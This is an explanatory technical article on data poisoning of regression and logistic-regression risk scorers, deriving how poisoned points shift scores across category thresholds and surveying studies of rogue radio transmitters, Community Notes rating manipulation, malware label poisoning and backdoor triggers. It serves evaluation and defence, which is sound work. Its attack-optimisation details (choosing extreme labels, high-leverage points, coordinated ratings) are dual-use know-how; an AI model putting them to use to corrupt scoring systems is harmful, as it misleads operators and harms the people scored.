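# How data poisoning shifts learned risk scores across classification thresholds

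## Risk scores, thresholds and poisoned training data

Many security systems use a model trained on past data to give each thing they monitor a risk score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how dangerous it is. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) simulates a network of cheap radios that pick up the transmissions in an area, with a model that scores every transmitter. Ordinary civilian transmitters should score near 0 and hostile ones, which the paper calls "rogue agents", near 1. An operator would act on the high scores. Because encryption hides the content of the messages, the model relies on outward signs such as how long a transmission lasts and how much time passes between messages.

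The model learns these signs from recordings of known transmitters, made when the network is first set up. A rogue agent that knows this can change the way it transmits during that period. The model then learns a distorted pattern, which can change the score of any transmitter, including those of civilians who did nothing different. Deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning.

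An *entity* is anything that receives a score, such as a transmitter, a login, a loan applicant or a software flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, for instance, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each published flaw.

### How a model learns a score

A training example pairs an entity's features, written as a list of numbers x, with a label y, which is the answer the model should have given. The simplest model is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

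f(x) = w·x + b

Training means searching for the weights w and the constant b that make the following quantity as small as possible over the n examples:

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between predicted and true values. The second is a penalty on large weights, which keeps the model from fitting noise in the data; λ sets its strength. The radio study uses ridge regression, a linear model with this penalty. Because the errors are squared, an example that the model misses by 0.4 adds sixteen times as much to the MSE as one it misses by 0.1, so a few badly placed examples can change the weights substantially.

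Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate two kinds of learning by the label. In regression the label is a continuous number, such as a risk of 0.35. In classification it is a class, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". A classifier can still produce a score if it outputs the probability of a class, and logistic regression is the standard example. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write its output as

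m(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·x))

where β holds the weights. The labels are all 0 or 1, but the output lies strictly between them. (A linear regression has no such guarantee and can give an odd entity a score of 1.2.) Training charges the model −log of the probability it gave to the true class. If a harmless login gets a score of 0.6, the charge is −log 0.4, about 0.92; at a score of 0.9 it is about 2.3. As in ridge regression, there is a penalty on large weights.

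A score of 0.7 from a regression model estimates a risk value that somebody assigned to the training examples, while 0.7 from a classifier is supposed to mean that about seven in ten entities with that score belong to the dangerous class. The attacker also has more freedom over labels in regression. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) is the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. Its attacker can set a poisoned label anywhere in the permitted range and tune it together with the features. A two-class model has only two possible labels, and Costa and colleagues fix the poisoned labels in advance, so their attacker can change only the features.

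### From a score to a category

People rarely act on the raw risk score. They divide the scores into bands at one or more thresholds and treat all scores in a band alike. For example, with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6, entities scoring 0.61 and 0.95 are both "high risk", while one scoring 0.59 is not.

Two common ways to set a threshold are to choose a score, as above, and to choose a percentile rank, usually because people can review only so many cases a day. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes the second method for a system that scores logins, where each item scored is one user's activity on one day. If the security team can review k alerts a day and the system scores N items a day, the threshold is the 1 − k/N quantile of recent scores. In the paper's test, the limit was 10 alerts a day and the system scored roughly 820 items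 a day, so the threshold was at about the 98.8th percentile. A person reviews cases above this threshold. Above a second, higher threshold, the system can make some automatic responses without anyone's approval.

Unlike both kinds above, their score needs no labels. The model learns what normal activity looks like and gives high scores to whatever departs from it. On real intrusions by a test team, the detector did worse than two simple baselines, and Ghantasala and colleagues present the system as a design whose effectiveness they have not shown. The system is useful here for the thresholds.

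Poisoning can make the top category grow or shrink if the threshold is a fixed score. If the operator instead uses a percentile and recomputes the threshold on the new scores, the category stays the same size, so an entity that moves in pushes another one out.

### What poisoning changes

Models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and US and foreign partner agencies, gives this as the basic reason poisoning works.

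The effect of poisoning on a score is found by comparing a *clean model*, trained without the poisoned examples, with a *poisoned model*, trained by the same procedure with them included. Suppose ten transmitters in the training data behave identically and their labels average 0.7. A clean model that minimises squared error, and has no other information, gives that behaviour a score of 0.7. If an attacker adds two transmitters with the same behaviour and a label of 0, the poisoned model's score falls to 7/12, or about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.6 for "high", every transmitter that behaves this way drops from "high" to "medium".

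The drop of about 0.12 is the *score shift*, the poisoned model's score minus the clean model's. The distance from the clean score to the nearest threshold, here 0.1, is the *margin*. The move to another category is a *reclassification*.

The *poisoning rate* is the share of poisoned examples in the whole training set, p/(n + p) for p poisoned and n clean examples. In the toy case it is 2/12, or 17%. Jagielski and colleagues also use the ratio p/n, which is easy to confuse with the rate. Adding 20 poisoned examples to 100 clean ones gives a ratio of 20% but a rate of 16.7%.

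Experiments seldom use a poisoning rate above 20%. Jagielski and colleagues justify this limit by arguing that attackers can plausibly control only a small fraction of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or of the packets on a network. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, think higher rates are realistic where the data comes from sensors. A few suppliers make most of the devices, and the devices share the same flaws, so an attacker who has broken into one can break into another with almost no extra effort. An attacker with many devices can also make a smaller change on each, which is harder to notice. Both arguments seem right for the systems they address, so the 20% convention is a poor guide to any particular system. In the radio network, the upper limit is the share of recorded transmitters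 that belong to rogue agents, and the people setting up the network may not know that share.

The rate also doesn't measure what the attacker can do to each example. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish attacks on labels, attacks on features and attacks on both. A rogue agent that disguises its transmissions controls only its own features. The attack in the radio experiment also rewrites labels, so it requires a stronger attacker than the one in the scenario that motivates it.

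### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also lower its score through evasion, which means changing its own behaviour once the model is in use. If f is the clean model and x the entity's usual features, evasion replaces f(x) with f(x′), so the inputs change but the model does not. Poisoning replaces f(x) with f̃(x), where f̃ is the poisoned model and the inputs can be exactly what they were. For example, a rogue agent that goes quiet after the radios are running lowers only its own score. If it goes quiet while the radios are recording their training data, it may alter the scores of transmitters it has never come near.

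Evasion is easier to find in practice than poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that sends the cases it is unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 pages that someone had altered to fool the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image. The altered pages ended up in a middle category, and the scores of all other pages did not change. A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to any input it wants the model to get wrong.

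Poisoning changes the model for everyone, but it does not necessarily move everyone's score by much. How far the effect spreads depends on the kind of model. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), an attacker adds between one and five rows to a training table to flip the predicted class of a chosen target. On a dataset named "california", one row was enough to flip every target when the model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. One row flipped 23% of targets for CatBoost, another tree-based method, and none for logistic regression. Five rows flipped every target for CatBoost but only 2% for logistic regression. Logistic regression was less resistant on a dataset named "climate-model", where five rows flipped 35% of its targets.

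### Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning

Those are *targeted* attacks, aimed at particular entities. An *indiscriminate* attack tries to make the model worse overall. The security literature also calls targeted attacks integrity attacks and indiscriminate ones availability attacks. Jagielski and colleagues write both as one problem with two layers. In the inner layer, the defender trains a model on the clean and poisoned data together. In the outer layer, the attacker picks the poisoned data that does the most damage to that model, measured on examples free of poison. Those examples are a representative sample for an indiscriminate attack and only the entities the attacker cares about for a targeted one. An attack can also fall between the two by aiming at a subpopulation, such as all entities that share certain features.

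Most research on poisoning regression models, including the radio study, concerns indiscriminate attacks meant to maximize the MSE. Such an attacker ignores thresholds, so any reclassification is a side effect. The attacker also does not care whether a score rises or falls, whereas a real rogue agent would want its own score lower. Vassilev and colleagues add that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because the damage is large. A targeted attack is designed to leave other entities' predictions unchanged, so an average over all entities can easily miss it.

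### How attackers reach the training data

Crowdsourcing is the most obvious way to poison training data, because an organisation that pays strangers to collect or label data often cannot check all of it. Malware detection has a similar weakness, since many detectors learn from labels on VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload a file and see which antivirus engines flag it. In *Trust under siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) put tiny malicious-looking patterns into harmless Android apps so that the engines would flag them. The attacker doesn't edit the labels directly, but a detector that later trains on them learns to treat harmless software as dangerous.

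Attackers can also poison sensor data. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal running, because sensor readings drift as equipment ages. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this retraining by feeding in the kind of signal that a corrupted sensor would produce. The detector learns to treat that signal as normal and later misses the real attack. Public and third-party data carries a similar risk on a larger scale, and the NSA warns in its guidance that buyers and users of such data should not assume it is clean.

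The last route requires good timing but no break-in. The rogue agents in the radio network use it, and login monitoring is vulnerable to it too. The system of Ghantasala and colleagues learns each user's habits from a recent window, 14 days by default. It excludes events it has flagged as suspicious, but any undetected intruder activity in that window becomes part of the system's baseline for normal behavior.

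There are few documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, and Vassilev and colleagues think it is hard to carry out because it requires some control over training. Their examples are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; campaigns that sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and a batch of altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal that led to that ransomware family being misclassified. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and a model that trains only once, on data from a closed source, is much harder to poison.

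### Counting the entities that move

The account of the Gmail and VirusTotal incidents gives no figure for how many emails or files ended up in the wrong category. Experiments usually report the rise in MSE, which does not measure how many cases change category. A score shift of 0.02 for every entity would barely affect the MSE of most models, yet it could reclassify every entity within 0.02 of a threshold. A shift from 0.65 to 0.95 is large but changes no category if the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6. The radio study found that poisoning altered the scores of nearly half the transmitters by at least 10%, but this does not show how many of them an operator would have treated differently.

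The *reclassification rate*, the share of entities whose category differs between the clean and the poisoned model, would settle this. The questions are how high that rate is for a given change in the training data, and whether it matters to the people who act on the categories.

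## Estimating how far poisoned data can move a score

An entity changes category when poisoning moves its score towards a threshold by more than its margin. An evaluator can calculate the margin from the clean model, but the shift depends on what the attacker does, so any estimate of it rests on assumptions about the attacker. Two evaluators who assume different attackers can get very different estimates for the same system.

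### Describing the attacker

An attacker may control the labels, the features or both. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning "clean-label" when someone else supplies the labels, as antivirus engines do for uploaded apps. It also matters whether the attacker adds examples or alters existing ones. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) models an attacker who can only change the labels of real examples, within a fixed budget. In its tests with 100 training points, the attack also raised the model's error on examples the attacker had not used to plan it.

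The next assumption is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing, though it may be able to send the model queries. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. White-box knowledge is a very strong assumption that researchers make mainly to test the worst case, but it is sometimes realistic. For example, the social network X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, its crowdsourced fact-checking system, with a 48-hour delay. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can therefore rerun the model.

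Papers define "black-box" and "gray-box" differently. Jagielski and colleagues call an attacker black-box if it knows the features and the learning algorithm but has to collect substitute training data. Vassilev and colleagues would count that attacker as gray-box.

The poisoning rate is the easiest assumption for evaluators to vary, and they seldom know the true rate, so it makes sense to try several.

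Attackers also differ in their aims. Besides separating indiscriminate from targeted attacks, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish "error-generic" attacks, where the attacker wants to cause errors of any kind, from "error-specific" ones, where the attacker wants a particular kind, such as scores that are too high. Most studies of regression, including theirs, simulate error-generic attacks.

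### The two-level problem

With these choices made, an evaluator can write out the two-layer problem that the attacker and the learner face. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned examples and θ the model's weights, including the constant. The attacker's problem is to

choose P to maximise W(D′, θ̃), where θ̃ is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

L is the training loss, for example the squared error plus a penalty. It includes the poisoned examples because the learner cannot tell them apart from the rest. W is the attacker's measure of damage, usually the mean squared error on a set D′ of clean examples. It leaves out the poisoned examples because errors on fake examples harm nobody.

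P affects W only through training, so trying every possible P would mean retraining the model each time, and there are far too many possibilities. A derivative would help, because it gives the direction in which a small change to a poisoned example does the most damage. But θ̃ is the result of a search, and it is not obvious that such a result has a derivative.

It has one if the learner's problem is convex and curves upwards in every direction. The training loss is then shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, where the slope is zero. A small change to a poisoned example changes the bowl slightly, and the lowest point moves a little. The slope has to be zero at the new lowest point too, which gives

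H·Δθ + Δg = 0, so Δθ = −H⁻¹Δg

Here Δg is the change in the slope at the old weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the bowl curves. The same Δg can move the lowest point much farther in a shallow bowl than in a steep one. Multiplying Δθ by the rate at which W changes with the weights gives the change in damage.

This only works if H has an inverse. Costa and colleagues prove that it always does in logistic regression with a ridge penalty, because the penalty adds curvature of at least 2λ in every direction. Without a penalty, two features that carry the same information can leave the loss flat in one direction, so its lowest point is not unique. Neural networks are harder because their loss has many local minima, and Jagielski and colleagues note that attacks on them need numerical approximations.

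Although the learner's problem is convex, the attacker's usually has many local maxima, so gradient ascent leads to one of them but not necessarily to the highest.

### The shift from one added point

For ordinary least squares, the linear model without a penalty, an exact formula gives the score shift caused by a given poisoned point, so no search is needed.

Put a 1 at the front of every feature list so that the constant becomes one more weight. The score of an entity x is then x′θ, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. X is the table of clean training features, with one row per example, and y is the list of their labels. At the clean solution θ̂, the slope of the loss is zero:

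X′(y − Xθ̂) = 0

Now the attacker adds one point with features x_c and label y_c. The new solution θ̃ satisfies

X′(y − Xθ̃) + x_c r̃ = 0, where r̃ = y_c − x_c′θ̃

Subtracting the second equation from the first and solving for the change in the weights gives

θ̃ − θ̂ = (X′X)⁻¹ x_c r̃

The remaining problem is that r̃, the poisoned point's error under the *new* model, is unknown. Let r = y_c − x_c′θ̂ be its error under the clean model, which anyone with that model can compute, and let h = x_c′(X′X)⁻¹x_c. Multiplying the last equation by x_c′ shows that the model's score at the poisoned point moves by h·r̃. Its error shrinks by the same amount, so r̃ = r − h·r̃, or r̃ = r/(1 + h). The score of any entity x therefore moves by

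x′(X′X)⁻¹x_c · r / (1 + h)

The residual r is the gap between a poisoned point's label and the clean model's score for that point. The shift is proportional to r, so it is zero when the two agree. For a poisoned point at a given location, the permitted label farthest from the clean model's score causes the largest shift.

The factor x′(X′X)⁻¹x_c measures how strongly the entity's score depends on what happens at x_c. With a single feature it equals

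1/n + (x − x̄)(x_c − x̄)/S

where x̄ is the average of the feature in the clean data and S is the sum of squared distances from that average. The 1/n part affects every entity equally and is small in a large dataset. The other part is large when the entity and the poisoned point are both far from the average on the same side. It is negative when they are on opposite sides, and an entity's score can then move in the opposite direction to the one in which the attacker pulled.

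The number h is the *leverage* of the poisoned point, which grows with the point's distance from the centre of the clean data. Dividing by 1 + h accounts for the fit moving towards the poisoned point, which reduces the error there and so weakens the point's pull on the fit.

Leverage and residuals also matter in privacy research. A private algorithm should give nearly the same output with or without any one person's data, which is close to requiring that no single poisoned example matter much. *Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (Brown, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) presents a private version of least squares, based on the observation that the solution is quite stable when no example has high leverage or a large residual. For well-behaved data with d features and n examples, leverage is around d/n, and a common rule of thumb flags anything above two or three times that.

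This gives a rough first estimate for a real system. With 10 features and 1,000 training examples, typical leverage is about 0.01. One poisoned point with typical features and a residual of −0.6 lowers the score of entities just like it by 0.01 × 0.6/1.01, or about 0.006. If the attacker adds m identical points, the shift is

x′(X′X)⁻¹x_c · m·r / (1 + m·h)

so 50 such points, a poisoning rate just under 5%, lower the same score by 0.2. None of them would look unusual from its features alone.

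The formula also has a version for deleting a point, given in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), in which 1 − h replaces 1 + h and h comes from the full dataset. An evaluator with a suspicious dataset can fit the model once and compute how every score would move if any one example were removed. These effects do not simply add up, because deleting one point changes the leverage of those that remain. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) derives this change. If an attacker has added two identical points, deleting either one has only a modest effect because the other still pulls the fit in the same direction, so checking one example at a time can underestimate the influence of both.

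### A worked example

Suppose a linear model has one feature and ten training points. Five points are at x = 0 with a label of 0.2, and five are at x = 1 with a label of 0.8. The line fitted to this unpoisoned data passes through both groups, so the score is 0.2 + 0.6x.

An attacker adds two points at x = 1 with a label of 0, a poisoning rate of 2/12 or 16.7%. Their residual is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Their leverage is 1/10 + 0.5²/2.5 = 0.2, exactly the average for ten points and two weights, so only their labels are odd. The score at x = 1 moves by

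0.2 × 2 × (−0.8) / (1 + 2 × 0.2) = −0.229

and falls from 0.8 to 0.571. With a threshold at 0.6, everything at x = 1 leaves the "high" category. At x = 0 the two parts of the dependence factor cancel (0.1 − 0.1), so that score stays at 0.2. The slope drops from 0.6 to 0.371, and an entity halfway between, at x = 0.5, loses half as much as one at x = 1.

The first poisoned point lowers the score at x = 1 by 0.133, and the second lowers it by a further 0.095. Each extra copy lowers the score by less because the score cannot fall below the poisoned label of 0. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, find a similar pattern for backdoor attacks on linear regression, where the effect at first rises in proportion to the poisoned share and then levels off. Their experiments on image classifiers followed the same curve. Halving the poisoning rate can therefore leave well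 over half of the effect in place.

The same number of poisoned examples can affect scores very differently. The table gives the scores at both ends of the line for several variations, each with two poisoned labels of 0.

| Clean training data | What the attacker does | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points each at 0 and 1 | Nothing | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Five points each at 0 and 1 | Adds two points at x = 1 | 0.200 | 0.571 |
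| Five points each at 0 and 1 | Adds two points at x = 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.717 |
| Five points each at 0 and 1 | Changes two existing labels at x = 1 | 0.200 | 0.480 |
| Five points each at 0.25 and 0.75, on the same clean line | Adds two points at x = 1 | 0.440 | 0.400 |

Points in the middle lower every score by 0.083. Changing two existing labels shifts scores more than adding two new points, because it also removes two correct labels that would have limited the shift.

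The last row is the most worrying. The clean line and clean scores are unchanged, but the training data sits closer to the middle, with nothing at the ends to hold the line in place. Two poisoned points tilt the line until the entities at x = 0 score slightly higher than those at x = 1. The poisoning rate and the clean scores are therefore not enough to estimate a shift. An evaluator also needs to know how well the clean data covers the region where the attacker might add points.

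Shifts in an unexpected direction also occur in real scoring systems. Users of X's Community Notes rate short corrections to posts, and X shows a note publicly if its learned score passes a threshold, typically 0.40. A model computes the score by minimising squared error with a ridge-type penalty. Selvam and colleagues show that a rating of "Not Helpful" can in some cases *raise* a note's score. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, they estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could move as many as 10.7% of them over the threshold. They studied the core model without X's other protections, and X has since added countermeasures.

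Least squares can be useful for studying classifiers, even though it is simple. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a linear regression classified images of handwritten digits with 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for logistic regression. The weights calculated directly for the linear regression after poisoning matched those of a retrained model almost perfectly.

### What a ridge penalty changes

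Ridge regression adds the total penalty nλ to each diagonal entry of X′X in the formula, except the entry for the constant. The rest of the derivation is the same, as long as the total penalty does not change when the attacker adds points. The larger matrix has a smaller inverse, so leverage falls. The penalty also pulls the clean scores towards their average, which changes the residuals.

In the worked example, a total penalty of 2.5 flattens the clean line to 0.35 + 0.3x. The two poisoned points at x = 1 then lower the score there by 0.15 instead of 0.229, but they also lower the score at x = 0 by 0.05, which they did not change without the penalty. The penalty also reduces the clean score at x = 1 from 0.8 to 0.65, cutting its margin above a threshold of 0.6 from 0.2 to 0.05. If an operator added the penalty and kept the old threshold, the poisoning would shift the score less, but every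 entity at x = 1 would still fall out of the "high" category, and its score would be further below the threshold (0.50 instead of 0.571).

More general results on whether a stronger penalty protects against poisoning are also mixed. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) examines how a tiny amount of contamination affects a ridge model's slope. The effect is the sum of two terms that can partly cancel. A stronger penalty shrinks both, but at different rates, so the total may grow before it falls to zero. Granziol and Flynn found that a stronger penalty tended to make backdoor attacks *more* successful in a realistic range of settings with about 1% of the data poisoned. A very strong penalty protects against poisoning, but only by giving every entity nearly the same score.

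### Attacks that also choose the label

Before 2018, research on poisoning dealt mostly with classifiers. The usual attack gave each poisoned example a wrong class and then adjusted only its features, because a class cannot change gradually. Jagielski and colleagues adapted such an attack to regression as a baseline. They then adjusted the labels too, because regression labels are continuous and the damage can be differentiated with respect to them.

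For least squares, each step along the derivative moves the poisoned label further from the clean line, which makes the residual larger. The reported MSE was 6.83 times that of the baseline attack, and in a test on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the attack changed most patients' doses. A cruder attack, which used only summary statistics of the training data and the model's answers to queries, was slightly less effective. Keeping the training data secret may therefore protect a model less than one would hope.

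The same paper contains a result that helps in reading the rest of this literature. For least squares, maximising the error on the clean training data amounts to maximising the average squared difference between the poisoned and clean scores. The clean model's errors are uncorrelated with anything a linear model can produce, so the cross terms vanish and

rise in MSE on the clean training data = average squared score shift

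When poisoning shifts the scores, the increase in MSE equals the mean squared change in the scores. This is exact only for least squares without a penalty, measured on the clean training data. In the worked example, the scores of half the training points move by 0.229 and the rest do not move, so both quantities are 0.026. If poisoning raises the MSE by 0.01, a typical score has moved by about 0.1, the square root of the increase. The equality can therefore be used to estimate roughly how far scores moved from a published MSE, but not whose scores moved.

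### Logistic regression on eight datasets

Logistic regression passes β·x through an S-shaped curve to produce a score, so the same change in β·x moves an entity's score most when that score is near the middle of the range. If poisoning adds 0.4 to β·x, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.60, while a score of 0.9 rises only to 0.93.

There is no exact formula for the shift, so researchers have to measure it. Costa and colleagues tested attacks on eight public datasets on subjects such as breast cancer diagnosis, forged banknotes, radar signals and spam. They trained on 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest, using five random splits. The attacker added poisoned examples numbering 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the clean training set, so at most 16.7% of the combined training data was poisoned. The poisoned examples were split evenly between the two labels. The attacker chose their features, within the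 range of the clean data, to maximize the logistic loss on the clean training data.

The table shows how much test accuracy fell on average, where 0.1 means ten percentage points. An entity counts as positive if its score is at least 0.5.

| Dataset | Subject | Fall at 5% budget | Fall at 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | Forged banknotes | 0.132 | 0.287 |
| Spambase | Spam email | 0.260 | 0.267 |
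| College | Type of university | 0.144 | 0.185 |
| fgl | Forensic glass | 0.015 | 0.171 |
| Biopsy | Breast cancer | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Ionosphere | Radar signals | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| OJ | Brand of orange juice | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| Smarket | Direction of the stock market | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Accuracy can only fall if entities change class, so at least 29% of the banknotes changed class at the highest budget. But entities can also change class without accuracy falling, if new correct answers cancel out new errors. This could have happened to many entities in Smarket, where the clean model is right 51.2% of the time, little better than a coin toss, and has almost no accuracy to lose. The small falls in accuracy on Smarket therefore don't show that the model resists poisoning.

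Accuracy can also be misleading when one class is much more common. In College, 73% of the universities belong to one class, so a model can be right most of the time by always choosing it. Costa and colleagues therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient as well, which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to the true classes. On College it fell close to zero at the two highest budgets, although accuracy had dropped by less than a fifth.

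On Spambase, nearly all the drop in accuracy came at the smallest poisoning budget, but the loss that the attacker was maximising kept rising, from about 908 to 998, as the budget grew from 5% to 20%. One explanation is that scores continued to move without crossing 0.5. A system with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.8 might have registered those movements.

The differences between datasets are large, and nobody has yet explained them. Costa and colleagues suggest that the distance of the clean scores from the threshold and the curvature of the training loss may matter, but they did not measure either. For now, an evaluator cannot rely on a result from a similar dataset.

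### Why a simulated attack gives a lower bound

The attacks in the table came from a method that finds a local maximum. Costa and colleagues ran it from five random starting points and kept the strongest attack, but a stronger one may exist. In a separate experiment, they searched for the worst case with software that can, in principle, prove it has found it. None of the 128 one-hour runs produced a proof. Even with their best formulation, the largest possible loss could still have been 4% to 78% higher than the loss from the strongest attack they found, depending on the dataset and budget.

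A simulated attack gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker with the assumed powers can do. If the simulation moves scores by 0.15, another attack with the same powers might still move them by 0.2. A simulation that hardly moves any scores is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have missed more damaging poisoned data.

The estimate also depends on the attacker's assumed powers. Costa and colleagues let the attacker use combinations of features that may not exist in reality, such as a tissue sample with impossible measurements. A real attacker who can only submit real samples, or who has to avoid detection, may do less. To get a lower bound for a real system, an evaluator has to restrict the simulated attacker to what a real one could do there.

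An upper bound needs a proof that covers every attack, and such proofs exist only for some models. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, study a model with one feature that predicts a record's position in a sorted database. They prove where a single poisoned record does the most damage. To poison several records, the usual attack adds the most damaging one, then the next, and so on. Sato and colleagues found cases where this is not the best possible attack, contrary to what earlier work had assumed. They also derived an upper bound on the MSE under any attack. Over 3,000 cases, the bound was on average 3% above what the usual attack achieved, and never more than 25% above. Simulating the usual attack therefore gives a result close to the worst case in this setting, but the worst case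 is much harder to bound for a risk score with dozens of features.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the error of small neural networks, and tests them on household electricity use data. The limits remained informative even when the assumed attacker could alter all 10,000 training examples. They loosen as the attacker gets stronger, and do so sooner at a higher learning rate.

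These ceilings limit the average error, so one entity's score can move much further than is typical. Suppose a proof guarantees that poisoning cannot raise the MSE of a least-squares model by more than 0.001 on its 100 clean training entities. A typical shift is then at most about 0.03. But the guarantee would still hold if 99 scores stayed the same and the last one moved by about 0.32, enough to take it from the middle of "low" to "high" in a system with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.4.

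## Finding which entities cross a threshold

Whether an entity changes category depends on the direction of its score shift as well as the size. Write s for the clean score, Δ for the shift and t for a threshold. The entity crosses t if

Δ has the same sign as t − s, and |Δ| > |t − s|

With several thresholds, the one nearest an entity's score may lie in the opposite direction from the expected shift. An evaluator who expects scores to fall should therefore measure each margin from the score to the nearest threshold below it.

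An entity's margin, the distance from its clean score to the nearest threshold, is not enough to predict whether poisoning will change its class. In the worked example, two poisoned points flattened the line from 0.2 + 0.6x to 0.2 + 0.371x. Suppose the thresholds are at 0.4 and 0.7. An entity at x = 0.8 has a clean score of 0.68, only 0.02 below the 0.7 threshold, but its score falls to 0.50 and it stays "medium". An entity at x = 1 has a larger margin of 0.1, yet it drops from "high" to "medium".

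Now take 1,000 entities spread evenly over x from 0 to 1.

| Category | Scores | Entities under the clean model | Entities under the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.4 | 333 | 538 |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.7 | 500 | 462 |
| High | Above 0.7 | 167 | 0 |

The average score falls by 0.114. All 167 "high" entities become "medium" and 205 "medium" entities become "low", so 372 entities change category in total. An operator watching only the size of the "medium" category would see it shrink by 38.

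### Estimating the share that crosses

An evaluator with both the clean and poisoned models can count the entities whose scores cross the threshold. Without the poisoned model, the evaluator can still make a rough estimate by applying an assumed shift to the clean scores.

Suppose every score near t falls by a small amount δ. The entities that cross are the ones that scored between t and t + δ. If p(t) is the density of scores at t, meaning the share of entities per unit of score, then about p(t)·δ of all entities cross. When shifts differ, the same reasoning applies to each set of entities with a common shift. Adding the sets together gives

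share crossing t ≈ p(t) × average size of the shift among entities scoring near t

The average shift over *all* entities does not appear. Entities far from the threshold can move a long way without affecting the count.

Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, prove a closely related engineering formula for how a design change affects the chance that a structure exceeds a safety limit. Their version keeps the sign of each shift, so it gives the net change in the share above the threshold. The two versions can differ a lot. If the density is 2, and half the entities near the threshold rise by 0.05 while the other half fall by 0.05, then 10% of all entities cross but the share above the threshold stays the same.

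Few entities sit exactly on a threshold, so Au and Cao estimate both quantities from cases close to it. A narrow window contains few cases, so the estimate is noisy, but a wide one includes cases that are not near the threshold. For example, if 60 of 2,000 entities score within 0.01 of the threshold, the density is 60/2,000 divided by the window's width of 0.02, or 1.5. An assumed shift of 0.03 would reclassify about 4.5% of the entities, or 90.

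The proof assumes small shifts and smoothly distributed scores, but the shifts in the worked example are large enough to make the formula inaccurate. The score density there is 1/0.6, or 1.667, everywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Entities right at the 0.4 threshold shift by 0.076, which gives an estimate of 127 crossings. This is below the true figure of 205 because the shift grows with x. Using the shift of the last entity to cross, 0.123 at x = 0.538, gives the correct share (1.667 × 0.123 = 0.205), but finding that shift requires the poisoned model. At the 0.7 threshold, the formula predicts 317 crossings (1.667 × 0.190), although only 167 entities score above 0.7. With an attack a tenth as strong, the formula would predict 13 and 32 crossings at the two thresholds, and the true figures would be 13 and 33.

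The formula's error is worse when scores are clustered. In the earlier example of transmitters that all behave alike, each scored 0.7 and the threshold was 0.6. No transmitter scored near 0.6, so the formula predicts no crossings, yet a shift of 0.12 reclassified them all. Decision trees routinely produce such clusters because all entities that end up on the same branch get the same score.

Entities can also cross a threshold when the average score doesn't change. *Contributions of mean and shape of blood pressure distribution to worldwide trends*, which pools 1,018 studies, separates two reasons why more or fewer people may have raised blood pressure. The average can change, or the distribution can change shape around the same average. Poisoning can change the shape of a score distribution in the same way. If the attacker in the worked example adds one point at x = 1 with a label of 0 and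 one at x = 0 with a label of 1, the line becomes 0.333 + 0.333x and the average score stays at 0.5. All 167 "high" entities still become "medium", and so do 133 "low" ones.

### Testing one entity at a time

For a single entity, an evaluator can use the clean model's derivatives to estimate the shift and check whether it exceeds the margin. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) does this for logistic regression, using loan-default data and several text datasets. The algorithm estimates how far relabeling each training example would move the entity's score, then adds the estimates, largest first, until the clean score plus the total shift passes the threshold.

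The researchers checked the results by changing those labels and retraining. On the loan data, the algorithm found a set of labels for 61% of the cases tested, and retraining confirmed the flip in 80% of those. Confirmation rates on the other datasets ranged from 51% to 87%. Errors on this scale are not surprising, since the effects of single examples do not just add up. The estimate is good enough for a shortlist, but an evaluator should retrain before relying on it.

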